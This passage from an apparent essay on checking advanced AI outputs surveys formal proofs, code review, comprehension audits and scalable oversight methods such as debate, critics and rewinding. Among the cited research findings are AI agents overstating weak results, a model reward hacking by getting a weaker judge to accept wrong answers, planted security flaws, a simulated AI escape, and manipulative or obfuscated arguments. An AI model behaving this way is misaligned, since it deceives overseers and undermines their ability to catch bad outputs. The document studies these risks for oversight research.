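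They demonstrate this with the school-level fact that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, which did not confirm the original argument.

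They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs halt. That result concerns methods that must work for every possible text, so it does not rule out comparing one particular lemma with its translation. They made such a comparison themselves, although they found it delicate and very time-consuming.

In such cases, people can safely accept the theorem stated in Lean, but they still have to check the report's lemmas before using them elsewhere. Alpöge's proof avoided this mismatch because it came without a written argument.

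### Acceptance without understanding

Many mathematicians think a certificate of this kind misses the point of their work. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao and Peter Scholze, argued that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a useful target because a solution nearly always brought new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce true statements faster than anyone can absorb them, and so damage the field that the ideas came from.

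The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that the standards for it have always changed. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups took decades and thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

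Scholze had proved a difficult theorem but still had small doubts about it, and a team under Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean. According to a presentation on Lean's website (2026), the team did this without fully understanding the proof, and simplified it along the way. Scholze described Lean as an assistant for getting through the "thick jungle" of the argument.

People are now trying to understand Alpöge's proof too. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen assumptions stated in classical language, but it doesn't prove any of them outright.

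The first premise requires only that people can reject bad outputs, not that they learn from good ones, so the medallists' complaint does not weaken it. But people can do less with an output they accept without understanding. A number theorist can rely on the Riemann hypothesis in further work without understanding its proof. Someone has to know why the proof works, though, to adapt the method to a different problem or to notice that a slightly different question would have been more useful.

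### How far the method extends

Proof can also establish that software meets its specification. De Moura's lecture slides *Lean* (2026) describe how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression program zlib in Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem covers every compression level and every input smaller than about one gigabyte, which is more inputs than any amount of testing could cover.

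But the theorem does not require the program to make anything smaller, so two programs that left the data untouched would also satisfy it. Users would also want to know that the output is in the standard zlib format and that the program finishes in a reasonable time. Engineers can state these requirements precisely, and in principle an AI could prove that a program meets them, but the people who commission the program still have to notice what is missing from the specification.

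The claim that a vaccine prevents illness in at least 90 percent of adults can be made precise, but nobody has axioms describing the human immune system from which to prove it. A proof about a simplified model of the body would be only as reliable as the model, so the health agency would still need trials.

No one can write even the specification for a good pension law. A government could ask for a law under which the pension fund never runs out of money in the next fifty years. Given certain assumptions about births, wages and investment returns, an AI could prove that a law paying no pensions meets this requirement. If the government also required a minimum pension, a law that starts paying at the age of 95 might pass. Each added requirement would exclude some bad laws, but no list of requirements would settle how much today's workers owe to today's pensioners, or how to treat someone who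 gave up a job to spend years caring for a sick parent.

Miranda is more optimistic and suggests that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. He may be right that a rich enough formal language could express any definite view of a good pension law. But people disagree about which view is right, and few hold one definite enough to write down. They would also need a way to check that the formula matched what they meant. Mathematicians can do this for the Riemann hypothesis because they already agree on what it means. Voters have no such agreement about pensions, so if they adopted an AI's definition of a good law, they would have to judge that definition much as they would have judged the law itself.

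## Research, code and plans that people have to judge

Most of the work people want from a very capable AI is more like the pension law than the Riemann hypothesis. No one can write a complete specification for a good research paper, a well-designed program or a sensible ten-year plan for epidemics, so people have to judge the output themselves. How well they can judge it depends heavily on the field.

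### Three kinds of domain

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts fields into three kinds by how people evaluate work in them. In the first, which he calls "number go up", work succeeds if it improves a clear quantitative measure, such as how well a language model predicts text from the internet. Two engineers who disagree about a new training method can try it and compare the scores.

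The second kind is "normal science", in which Carlsmith includes physics, biology and mathematics. Scientists judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and they can't reduce these judgments to a single number. They often disagree, but rival interpretations usually predict different results, so another experiment can decide between them. Mathematicians can settle disagreements with proofs. Agreement is harder to reach in fields where experiments are limited. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited access to the living brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

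The third kind is conceptual research, such as philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debate. People can think and argue about these questions, but they never see the answer. No experiment can show them that their reasoning is wrong, so both sides of a dispute can remain confident indefinitely. Carlsmith believes such fields have made progress, but with far more lasting disagreement than the sciences. Alignment researchers even disagree about which work in their field is good, so it is unclear whose standards an AI would have to meet to match the best human experts.

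Whether a question is conceptual can change over time. Some early ideas about deceptive AI were purely conceptual until systems became capable enough for researchers to test those ideas. Carlsmith therefore counts research as conceptual if no test is available by the time people have to evaluate it. By this standard, much of a plan for closing borders in the next epidemic is conceptual. The epidemic may show whether the plan was good, but the government has to accept or reject it before then.

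A single plan can also contain all three kinds of question. Officials could measure how many doses a proposed vaccine factory makes in a month. Epidemiologists could compare the plan's assumptions about infection with data from past outbreaks. But neither group can test how much schooling children should lose to protect older people, and their confidence in the rest of the plan is no reason to trust what it recommends on schooling.

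### Code and the limits of review

People can check software by running it, but automatic tests cover only what someone thought to test, so most companies also have people read new code. A developer submits each change as a "pull request", and a colleague reviews it before the company merges it into the product.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to code review when output grew. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. Adoption was voluntary,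 so the researchers can't say exactly how much of the increase AI caused. They estimate that it multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09, the latter being the full increase.

The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many, and the typical pull request was also longer. Humans reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and to have given very little of it to the additional code.

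He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. The share of pull requests that were "reverts", which undo earlier changes that turned out badly, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the company's code.

This is good evidence against a sudden wave of obvious failures. But developers revert only the faults that they notice and think worth undoing, so the revert rate is roughly the share of accepted changes that are bad multiplied by the share of those that someone later reverts. The rate would be 2 percent if 4 percent of changes were bad and developers reverted half of them, but also if 8 percent were bad and developers reverted a quarter. With fewer people reading the code, the share of bad changes that get reverted may well have fallen, although the automated reviewers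 may also have lowered the share of changes that are bad by catching mistakes early.

The number of faults can also grow while the rate stays stable. If the share of bad changes stayed the same while the total number of changes rose 3.1 times, the company merged 3.1 times as many bad changes. He and colleagues add that revert rates miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain, which a company may discover only years later.

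Open-source AI projects show a similar decline in attention. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined code from 224 organisations and found that the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in mid-2026 as in early 2024. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. Comments per line would fall by roughly this much if reviewers wrote as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code.

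Researchers have long expected human oversight to fail once AI systems produce work too difficult for experts to understand. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of output could overwhelm oversight much sooner. This is a problem for the first premise of the asymmetry argument even when each output is simple enough to check, because the people who could reject a bad one may never read it.

### Comprehension audits

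Several leading AI companies report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose comprehension audits to test whether a company's staff still understand the work they approve.

An independent auditor with access to the company's code and records would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains its models. The people responsible would get short notice, so they couldn't easily cram, and would then answer questions for perhaps ninety minutes, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They could use AI to find and display files, but not to answer the questions. For each important aspect of the design, the software's behaviour and the decisions behind them, at least one person would have to give an adequate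 explanation. The standard for experimental results would be lower, and nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can.

The auditor would then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company would have to pause every release that depended on the work until its staff could show they understood it. After repeated fails, the team would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases.

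Auditors could examine a sample of the work instead of all of it. If a fraction q of a company's projects would fail, the probability that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The same chance takes 90 audits if 5 percent would fail, and 459 if 1 percent would. Random audits are therefore well suited to detecting a general loss of understanding, but they could easily miss the one badly understood component that causes a disaster. To catch rarer problems, Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors also follow up on warning signs, such as a sharp drop in review comments.

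No AI company has tried the scheme. Its proposers acknowledge that auditors may hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access, and that competing companies will want to weaken the rules. Human understanding may also be hard to maintain. The proposers cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were worse at reading and debugging code than those who did not.

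Even a perfect audit would test only whether people understand the work, and people who understand it can still be wrong about whether it is correct. Alfred Kempe could no doubt have explained every step of his faulty proof of the four colour theorem. Nobody could have passed an audit on Alpöge's proof, but mathematicians were right to accept it. Understanding matters most where there is no stronger check, as with most research and nearly all plans. But a company that required it everywhere could use a superintelligence only for work its staff could follow.

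### Experts judging AI research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had unusually well-prepared judges grade AI-written research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

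The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did almost all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but showed poor judgement. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small datasets, often artificial or assembled by hand, and abandoned those ideas within ten hours. They later presented weak negative results as important findings. One reviewer called the step from a few failed attempts to a general conclusion "a huge leap". An AI reviewer available to the agents also kept rejecting their drafts, and they responded mostly by adding caveats. Another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, though both companies have since released stronger models.

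These judges easily rejected bad research, but each had already spent months on the same question. Few reviewers could prepare so thoroughly, and if every check took that long, people would gain little by delegating the work. The judges also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Most importantly, both papers were plainly bad, so the study does not estimate how often judges would accept a polished paper with a hidden flaw, which is the more worrying case.

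Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. Because the conference rejects most submissions, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again.

Exaggerated results are much easier to spot when there is a number to compare them against. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved only 15 percent of that method's gain, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the models' write-ups overstated their results. Owen and Bye could detect the exaggeration because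 they could score both methods on the same scale, which a reader can't do with an exaggerated argument about the ethics of border closures.

Readers may also lack the materials for a proper check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research. Developers had released code for 83 percent of them, but only 38 percent came with the random starting values or detailed logs needed to reproduce a run.

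Non-experts are even less able to judge this work. In the 2024 experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it had been trained to win human approval, although later researchers found serious faults in that training. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Panels of three working without AI were right 62.5 percent of the time.

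The panels did worst on the questions that a Claude Sonnet model got wrong, where their help would have been most useful. They were right 36.7 percent of the time on their own, but only 20.6 percent when they could see three candidate answers from the model. Shi and colleagues did not design this as a controlled comparison, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the drop.

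### The "growing chasm"

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely cause is that developers can train a model on millions of attempts at a task if a program can grade them. Expert judgement is slower and more expensive, and the NeurIPS experiments suggest it is also inconsistent.

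AI can still improve at open-ended work while the gap widens. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the results to the standards they expect of people. The two best models scored 65 percent on average.

AI also does not have to master every part of research to speed it up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Cotra concludes that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing, or are about to advance, at least twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.

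The chasm partly supports the first premise, because it suggests that AI will become superhuman first at the tasks people can check best. But progress on those tasks also brings more code and experiments, and people still have to decide what the results mean and what to do next.

### Why imperfect checks may be enough

Science has been a great success even though its checks have always been imperfect. Machine learning has advanced rapidly despite erratic peer review, because researchers try published methods and abandon the ones that don't work. Carlsmith thinks this record justifies some optimism about AI research that people can test by experiment. He also has in mind AI systems about as good as the best human experts. Other experts already know how to judge work at that level, and such systems could run many experiments on better ways of evaluating research.

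These points matter less for the asymmetry argument. A bad paper usually does little damage before someone finds the mistake, but a dangerous plan may do a great deal. As Carlsmith points out, experts also judge their colleagues partly by what they know of them. They can usually assume that a colleague is trying to do good research, not merely to pass review, but they may lack such evidence about an AI's motives.

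Commercial demand is another reason for optimism. Companies want AI to design products, find medicines and plan business strategy, and they can't rely on it for these jobs unless someone can tell good work from bad. The same difficulty slows research on making AI more capable. Carlsmith therefore expects companies to put a lot of effort into better evaluation, and thinks much of what they learn will apply to alignment research. But he cautions that mistakes in other fields may matter less, so companies may settle for weaker checks, and that the improvements may come too late if AI capabilities grow very quickly.

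Buyers also reward only the quality they can recognise, which was Wentworth's complaint about his refrigerator. The company that He and colleagues studied had strong commercial reasons to want good code, but it responded to the surge in pull requests mainly with automated review, and its staff examined less of the code.

Market pressure is probably weakest for conceptual work. In a discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith agreed that companies will want AI to be good at the conceptual thinking that ordinary science requires. But scientists can test that thinking against experiments, and a business that follows a bad strategy will often see the result in its accounts. By contrast, a country can keep a pension law for decades while its citizens still disagree about whether it is fair.

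## Using AI systems to help check AI outputs

People who cannot check a long plan could ask other AI systems for help. Suppose a health ministry asks an AI whether to keep its stockpile of 20 million vaccine doses. The AI returns a 400-page analysis that recommends selling the stockpile because the country's factories could make 20 million new doses in ten weeks. This estimate uses a table on page 212 that gives the factories' output as 2 million doses a week. But the table's source lists 2 million a month, so replacing the stockpile would take ten months. An official reading the analysis at normal speed would probably miss the error, and nobody at the ministry has time to compare every figure with its source.

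Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI, often with help from other AI systems. If these methods work, the first premise of the asymmetry argument also applies to some outputs that people can't judge unaided.

### Dividing the work

The ministry could divide the analysis into, say, 2,000 factual claims and give each one, with its source, to a person or an AI. Whoever checks the table only has to compare a number and a unit with the factories' report, and would very likely notice the mistake. This method, called decomposition, works when every error is within a single piece. But two chapters might rely on the same nurses, one to staff the hospitals and the other to give vaccinations. Each chapter could pass its own check even though the plan needs more nurses than the country has.

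In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a model divided difficult questions into about nine smaller ones on average, answered them, and passed the ones it was least sure of to people. Compared with people working unaided, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search, though the samples were small. Accuracy did not rise on questions about whether someone was being deceptive. The model's smaller questions were about the subject matter of the conversations, such as the gardening advice in a chat about gardening, so it never asked people whether the AI in the chat was behaving suspiciously. An AI that divides up its own analysis could likewise leave out the most important question.

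### Asking for criticism

The ministry could instead ask a second AI to look for mistakes in the whole analysis. If this critic reports that page 212 presents a monthly figure as a weekly one, an official can open the factories' report and confirm it in a minute. In a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested a way to measure how much such a critic helps. Researchers take a real answer, plant a subtle flaw in it, and compare how often people find the flaw with and without the critic. In an experiment he described, people found more flaws in summaries when they were given AI-written criticism.

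In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic lowered the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected right answers. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

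In the other two combinations, the critic made no clear difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answers much less often after hearing from a critic. An official who passed on the criticism without reading the factories' report would make the same mistake.

Some criticism is too hard for an official to judge, such as an objection to a statistical model in an appendix. Leike proposed building up in levels. People evaluate the easiest tasks alone, harder tasks with an AI helper trained only on the easiest ones, and still harder tasks with a helper trained on the second level. He warned that it soon becomes difficult to know when to trust the helper, because a system might recognise the tasks on which nobody can catch it out.

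### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Only the winner gets a reward, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the ministry's case, one AI would defend the sale and the other would oppose it. The opponent would say the factories can't replace the doses in ten weeks, and the defender would point to the table. The opponent would then quote the factories' report, and the judge would have to read only that line to see who is right.

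Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. One states the calculation's result at the halfway point, and the other says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after 20 rounds the judge has only one step to check. Each further round doubles the length of the calculation that the judge can settle. The proposal included a mathematical result showing how far this narrowing can go. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with very little computing power can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class that includes working out who wins a long board game.

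An interactive proof can help check an AI's output using a single untrustworthy prover, but the standard method fails if the calculation includes asking a person for judgements. Debate between two systems still works in that case. However, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that debate requires one of the systems to argue for the right answer. That system must also be able to find its opponent's false step.

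### Flaws that neither side can find

Sometimes neither debater can find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime, divides the range where the smaller factor must lie into, say, ten parts, and claims that each part contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these ten claims is false but has to guess which. If it guesses wrong, the debate moves on to a true claim and the dishonest debater wins. If it guesses right, the dishonest debater divides that part into ten more. The honest debater's chance of guessing right three times in a row is one in a thousand.

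Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The ministry's analysis would contain one if its forecast depended on hundreds of small estimates that all looked plausible, but one was badly wrong. The opponent might know from past epidemics that the forecast can't be right, but be unable to show the judge which estimate is wrong. Such arguments arose unplanned in early experiments with debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether its estimated probability is too high or too low, and gains only if it is right. They repeat the process on the chosen part, and a human judges the final part. If one of ten parts is false and neither side knows which, the estimator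 can give each part a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true part, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so it gains little. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate will be off by only about 1 point.

They prove that for any prover there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power that prevents the prover from profiting on average from wrong answers. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every part of its own argument and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the claim that most of them did has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A conclusion that depends on ten steps all being right has ρ = 10, because each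 step might fail on a different occasion.

In a debate with d levels below the original question, the honest prover can get an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ = 10. The estimator needs about 1,500 times as much computation to keep a dishonest prover's gains below the smaller figure as to keep them below the larger one, other things being equal. If the honest prover has no stable argument, it may lose even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and rejecting both is safer.

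The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability badly. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error, and the revised paper is dated July 2026.

### Rewinding the AI

People may not have even one AI they can count on to argue for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single untrusted AI can still prove the result of a calculation to a weak checker if the calculation is robust, meaning that the result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements that go into it change. The paper also gives a method for judgements that follow a certain algebraic pattern, but other researchers have proved that no such method works for every calculation.

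Guan and colleagues reduce the work of checking by having the checker restore the AI to the same saved state before each question. Because the AI doesn't remember earlier questions, it can't adapt its answers to them, so its judgements are as fixed as if it had written them all down in advance. The checker confirms that the result follows from these judgements and tests a random sample of them. If changing 10 percent of the correct judgements wouldn't change the result, then a wrong result means that more than 10 percent of the AI's judgements are false. A random sample of 44 would then have a 99 percent chance of including a false one.

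In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, the checker needed about 80 judgements to verify a calculation that used 67 million judgements. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation was a simple majority vote, which people could have checked by sampling without the AI's help. Their guarantee fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the rewinding does not reset.

The ministry's analysis is not robust, because one wrong unit among 2,000 figures reverses the recommendation, and a random sample would probably miss it.

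### Limiting how often bad outputs get through

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do not try to show that any particular output is good. They limit how often bad ones get through. At each step a strong AI proposes several actions, including a harmless fallback such as doing nothing, and weaker overseers score each of them. The system then takes the action a with the highest value of

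U(a) − λΔ(a),

where U(a) is how useful the strong AI considers the action, Δ(a) is how far the overseers' scores for it differ in total from their scores for the fallback, and λ is the level of caution. Afterwards people observe the harm, ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the rate of harm they will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5 percent, one thoroughly bad outcome raises the level of caution as much as 19 good ones lower it.

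Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm is no higher than α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. For this to hold, the fallback must be harmless, the overseers must score every other action at least slightly differently from it, and people must be able to observe the harm. In a test on 300 software repairs, the researchers told a coding agent to plant a security flaw in its most thorough repair about half the time. With a target of 5 percent, repairs with planted flaws got through in 5.0 percent of cases. But the system solved only 14 percent of the problems, compared with 29 percent when it always used the most thorough repair.

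The method learns from harm that has already happened, so it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. The ministry can sell its stockpile only once, so the method would have no earlier sales to learn from.

### When the overseer is much weaker

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They had language models play four games against each other and measured the models' general ability on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A player with a 400-point lead wins about ten times in eleven. The following table gives the estimates for a 400-point gap.

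| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

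These estimates already include the benefit of a chain of overseers where that helps. In a chain, a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which people then trust to oversee the next. Each gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so a chain of five steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time succeeds only 59 percent of the time. In some of the hypothetical games that Engels and colleagues analysed, a chain raised the chance of success from about 5 to 95 percent. Chains helped most when extra ability benefited overseers more than the systems they oversaw. When the overseen system had the advantage even at equal ability, one step was usually best.

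The models in these games are now old and were only simulating deception, and the estimates treat the steps of a chain as independent, so the rates are a poor guide to what current systems would achieve. They are better evidence that a method can work well between models of similar capability and fail when the gap is large.

### Human judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people judged statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading an AI debate about them. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which was equally likely to be true or false. Pooling several people's answers, with more weight on the confident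 ones, gave the highest accuracy, which rose from 45.8 percent before a debate to 65.3 percent after it. People who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the sample.

Debate therefore helped, but about two in five people still chose the false statement. The debaters had at most 100 words a turn, and the judges mostly had to decide which AI to believe, which is harder than looking up a figure in a report. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people in which manipulative styles of argument shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

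Xu and colleagues found almost no benefit from combining human and AI judgements. On 952 questions, the best combination was right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 68.9 percent for the AI alone. They also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong and their help was most needed.

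Developers need far more judgments for training than people can give, so they also use AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy eventually fell. When the researchers added a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong, the judge remained accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent when it was trained on the true answers. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because the judge was biased towards length. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every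 time.

### Helpers with the same blind spots

A critic may overlook the same mistakes as the system it checks, especially if developers trained both on similar data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that mistakes were more similar among more capable models.

This limits what people gain by adding more helpers. Three critics that each miss 20 percent of errors would together miss only 0.8 percent if their misses were independent. But if half of each critic's misses come from a shared blind spot, the three together miss about 10 percent, and adding more critics with the same blind spot would not bring that below 10 percent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that using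 models from different families did not make their errors independent.

Using different models can still help. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven models from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but did not improve the accuracy of panels of copies of one model. Two systems might also cooperate to deceive the judge, a possibility Engels and colleagues did not study.

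The objection is much stronger against a panel's vote than against a critic that points to evidence. The official can confirm the mistake on page 212 without trusting the critic. Shared blind spots matter when the critic finds no mistakes, because that is then weak evidence that there are none.

### Questions without a fixed answer

The theorems about debate and rewinding assume that human judgement always gives the same, correct answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) relaxes this assumption by allowing the person checking to make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check, so someone has to measure or estimate both rates for each use.

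Even this requires a question with a factual answer. The ministry also has to decide how much money it would need to save to justify a higher risk of deaths in the next epidemic, and people disagree about this as they do about a fair pension law. The result of a debate would therefore depend on who judged it. If the right answer were defined as whatever a particular official would conclude after long reflection, a debate might reveal that conclusion, but other citizens would have no particular reason to accept it.

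AI systems can still help by separating factual disagreements from moral ones. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a judge can check. For the ministry, this might settle how fast the factories can work and leave officials to argue about how much risk is acceptable. Leike hoped for a similar division of labour, in which machines do the thinking that evaluation requires and people express their preferences. He also doubted that anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good.

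### Which outputs come within reach

AI help most expands what people can check when an output is too long or technical for one person but a critic can demonstrate each error briefly. For example, a critic can show that a large program has a bug by supplying an input that makes it fail. In a data analysis or research summary, the critic can point to the figure or source that the author misused. Many of these outputs would otherwise go unread, like the pull requests that reviewers approved without comment.

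These methods help much less when an output is safe only if the helpers have missed no flaw, as with a plan that may have a well-hidden purpose. They also help little with value judgements and with forecasts that nobody can test in time. Facts that are each true but misleading together are also difficult to catch, because checking them one by one would find no error.

These methods are mostly research proposals for now, and Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. If the ministry tried them, critics would probably find the error on page 212. If they then found nothing else, the ministry would have better grounds for trusting the corrected analysis than its own staff could have provided. But an undiscovered mistake could still kill thousands of people, so the ministry might sensibly keep some of the doses whatever the analysis recommends.

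## Harm done by reading an answer

A written answer can affect people as soon as they read it, and they may have to read it to decide whether to accept it. But the first premise of the asymmetry argument requires that people who examine an output and reject it are never worse off than before. That is nearly right for a vaccine, which does nothing until someone injects it, and the official who looks up the figure on page 212 runs no risk by doing so.

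An AI manipulates readers when it chooses an answer for its effect on them. To get the ministry to sell its vaccine stockpile, it might describe the savings vividly and put the risks in a dull appendix. This can happen without anyone intending it if developers trained the AI on answers that people liked.

An information hazard, in Bostrom's sense, is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. Suppose the ministry wants to prepare for mutations that would let a virus evade existing vaccines, and asks the AI which ones would do so. An attacker who read a correct answer would also learn what to build. The answer can be dangerous even if the AI is entirely honest, and a more accurate answer is more dangerous.

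A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because people hear it. If an AI forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and bring the bank down. The forecast will then look accurate, so comparing it with the outcome will not reveal the harm it caused.

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. Scepticism helps readers resist manipulation, but it does not stop them from learning how to make a weapon if the answer contains instructions. Keeping an answer secret may contain an information hazard, but the few officials who read it can still be manipulated.

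### An oracle's influence

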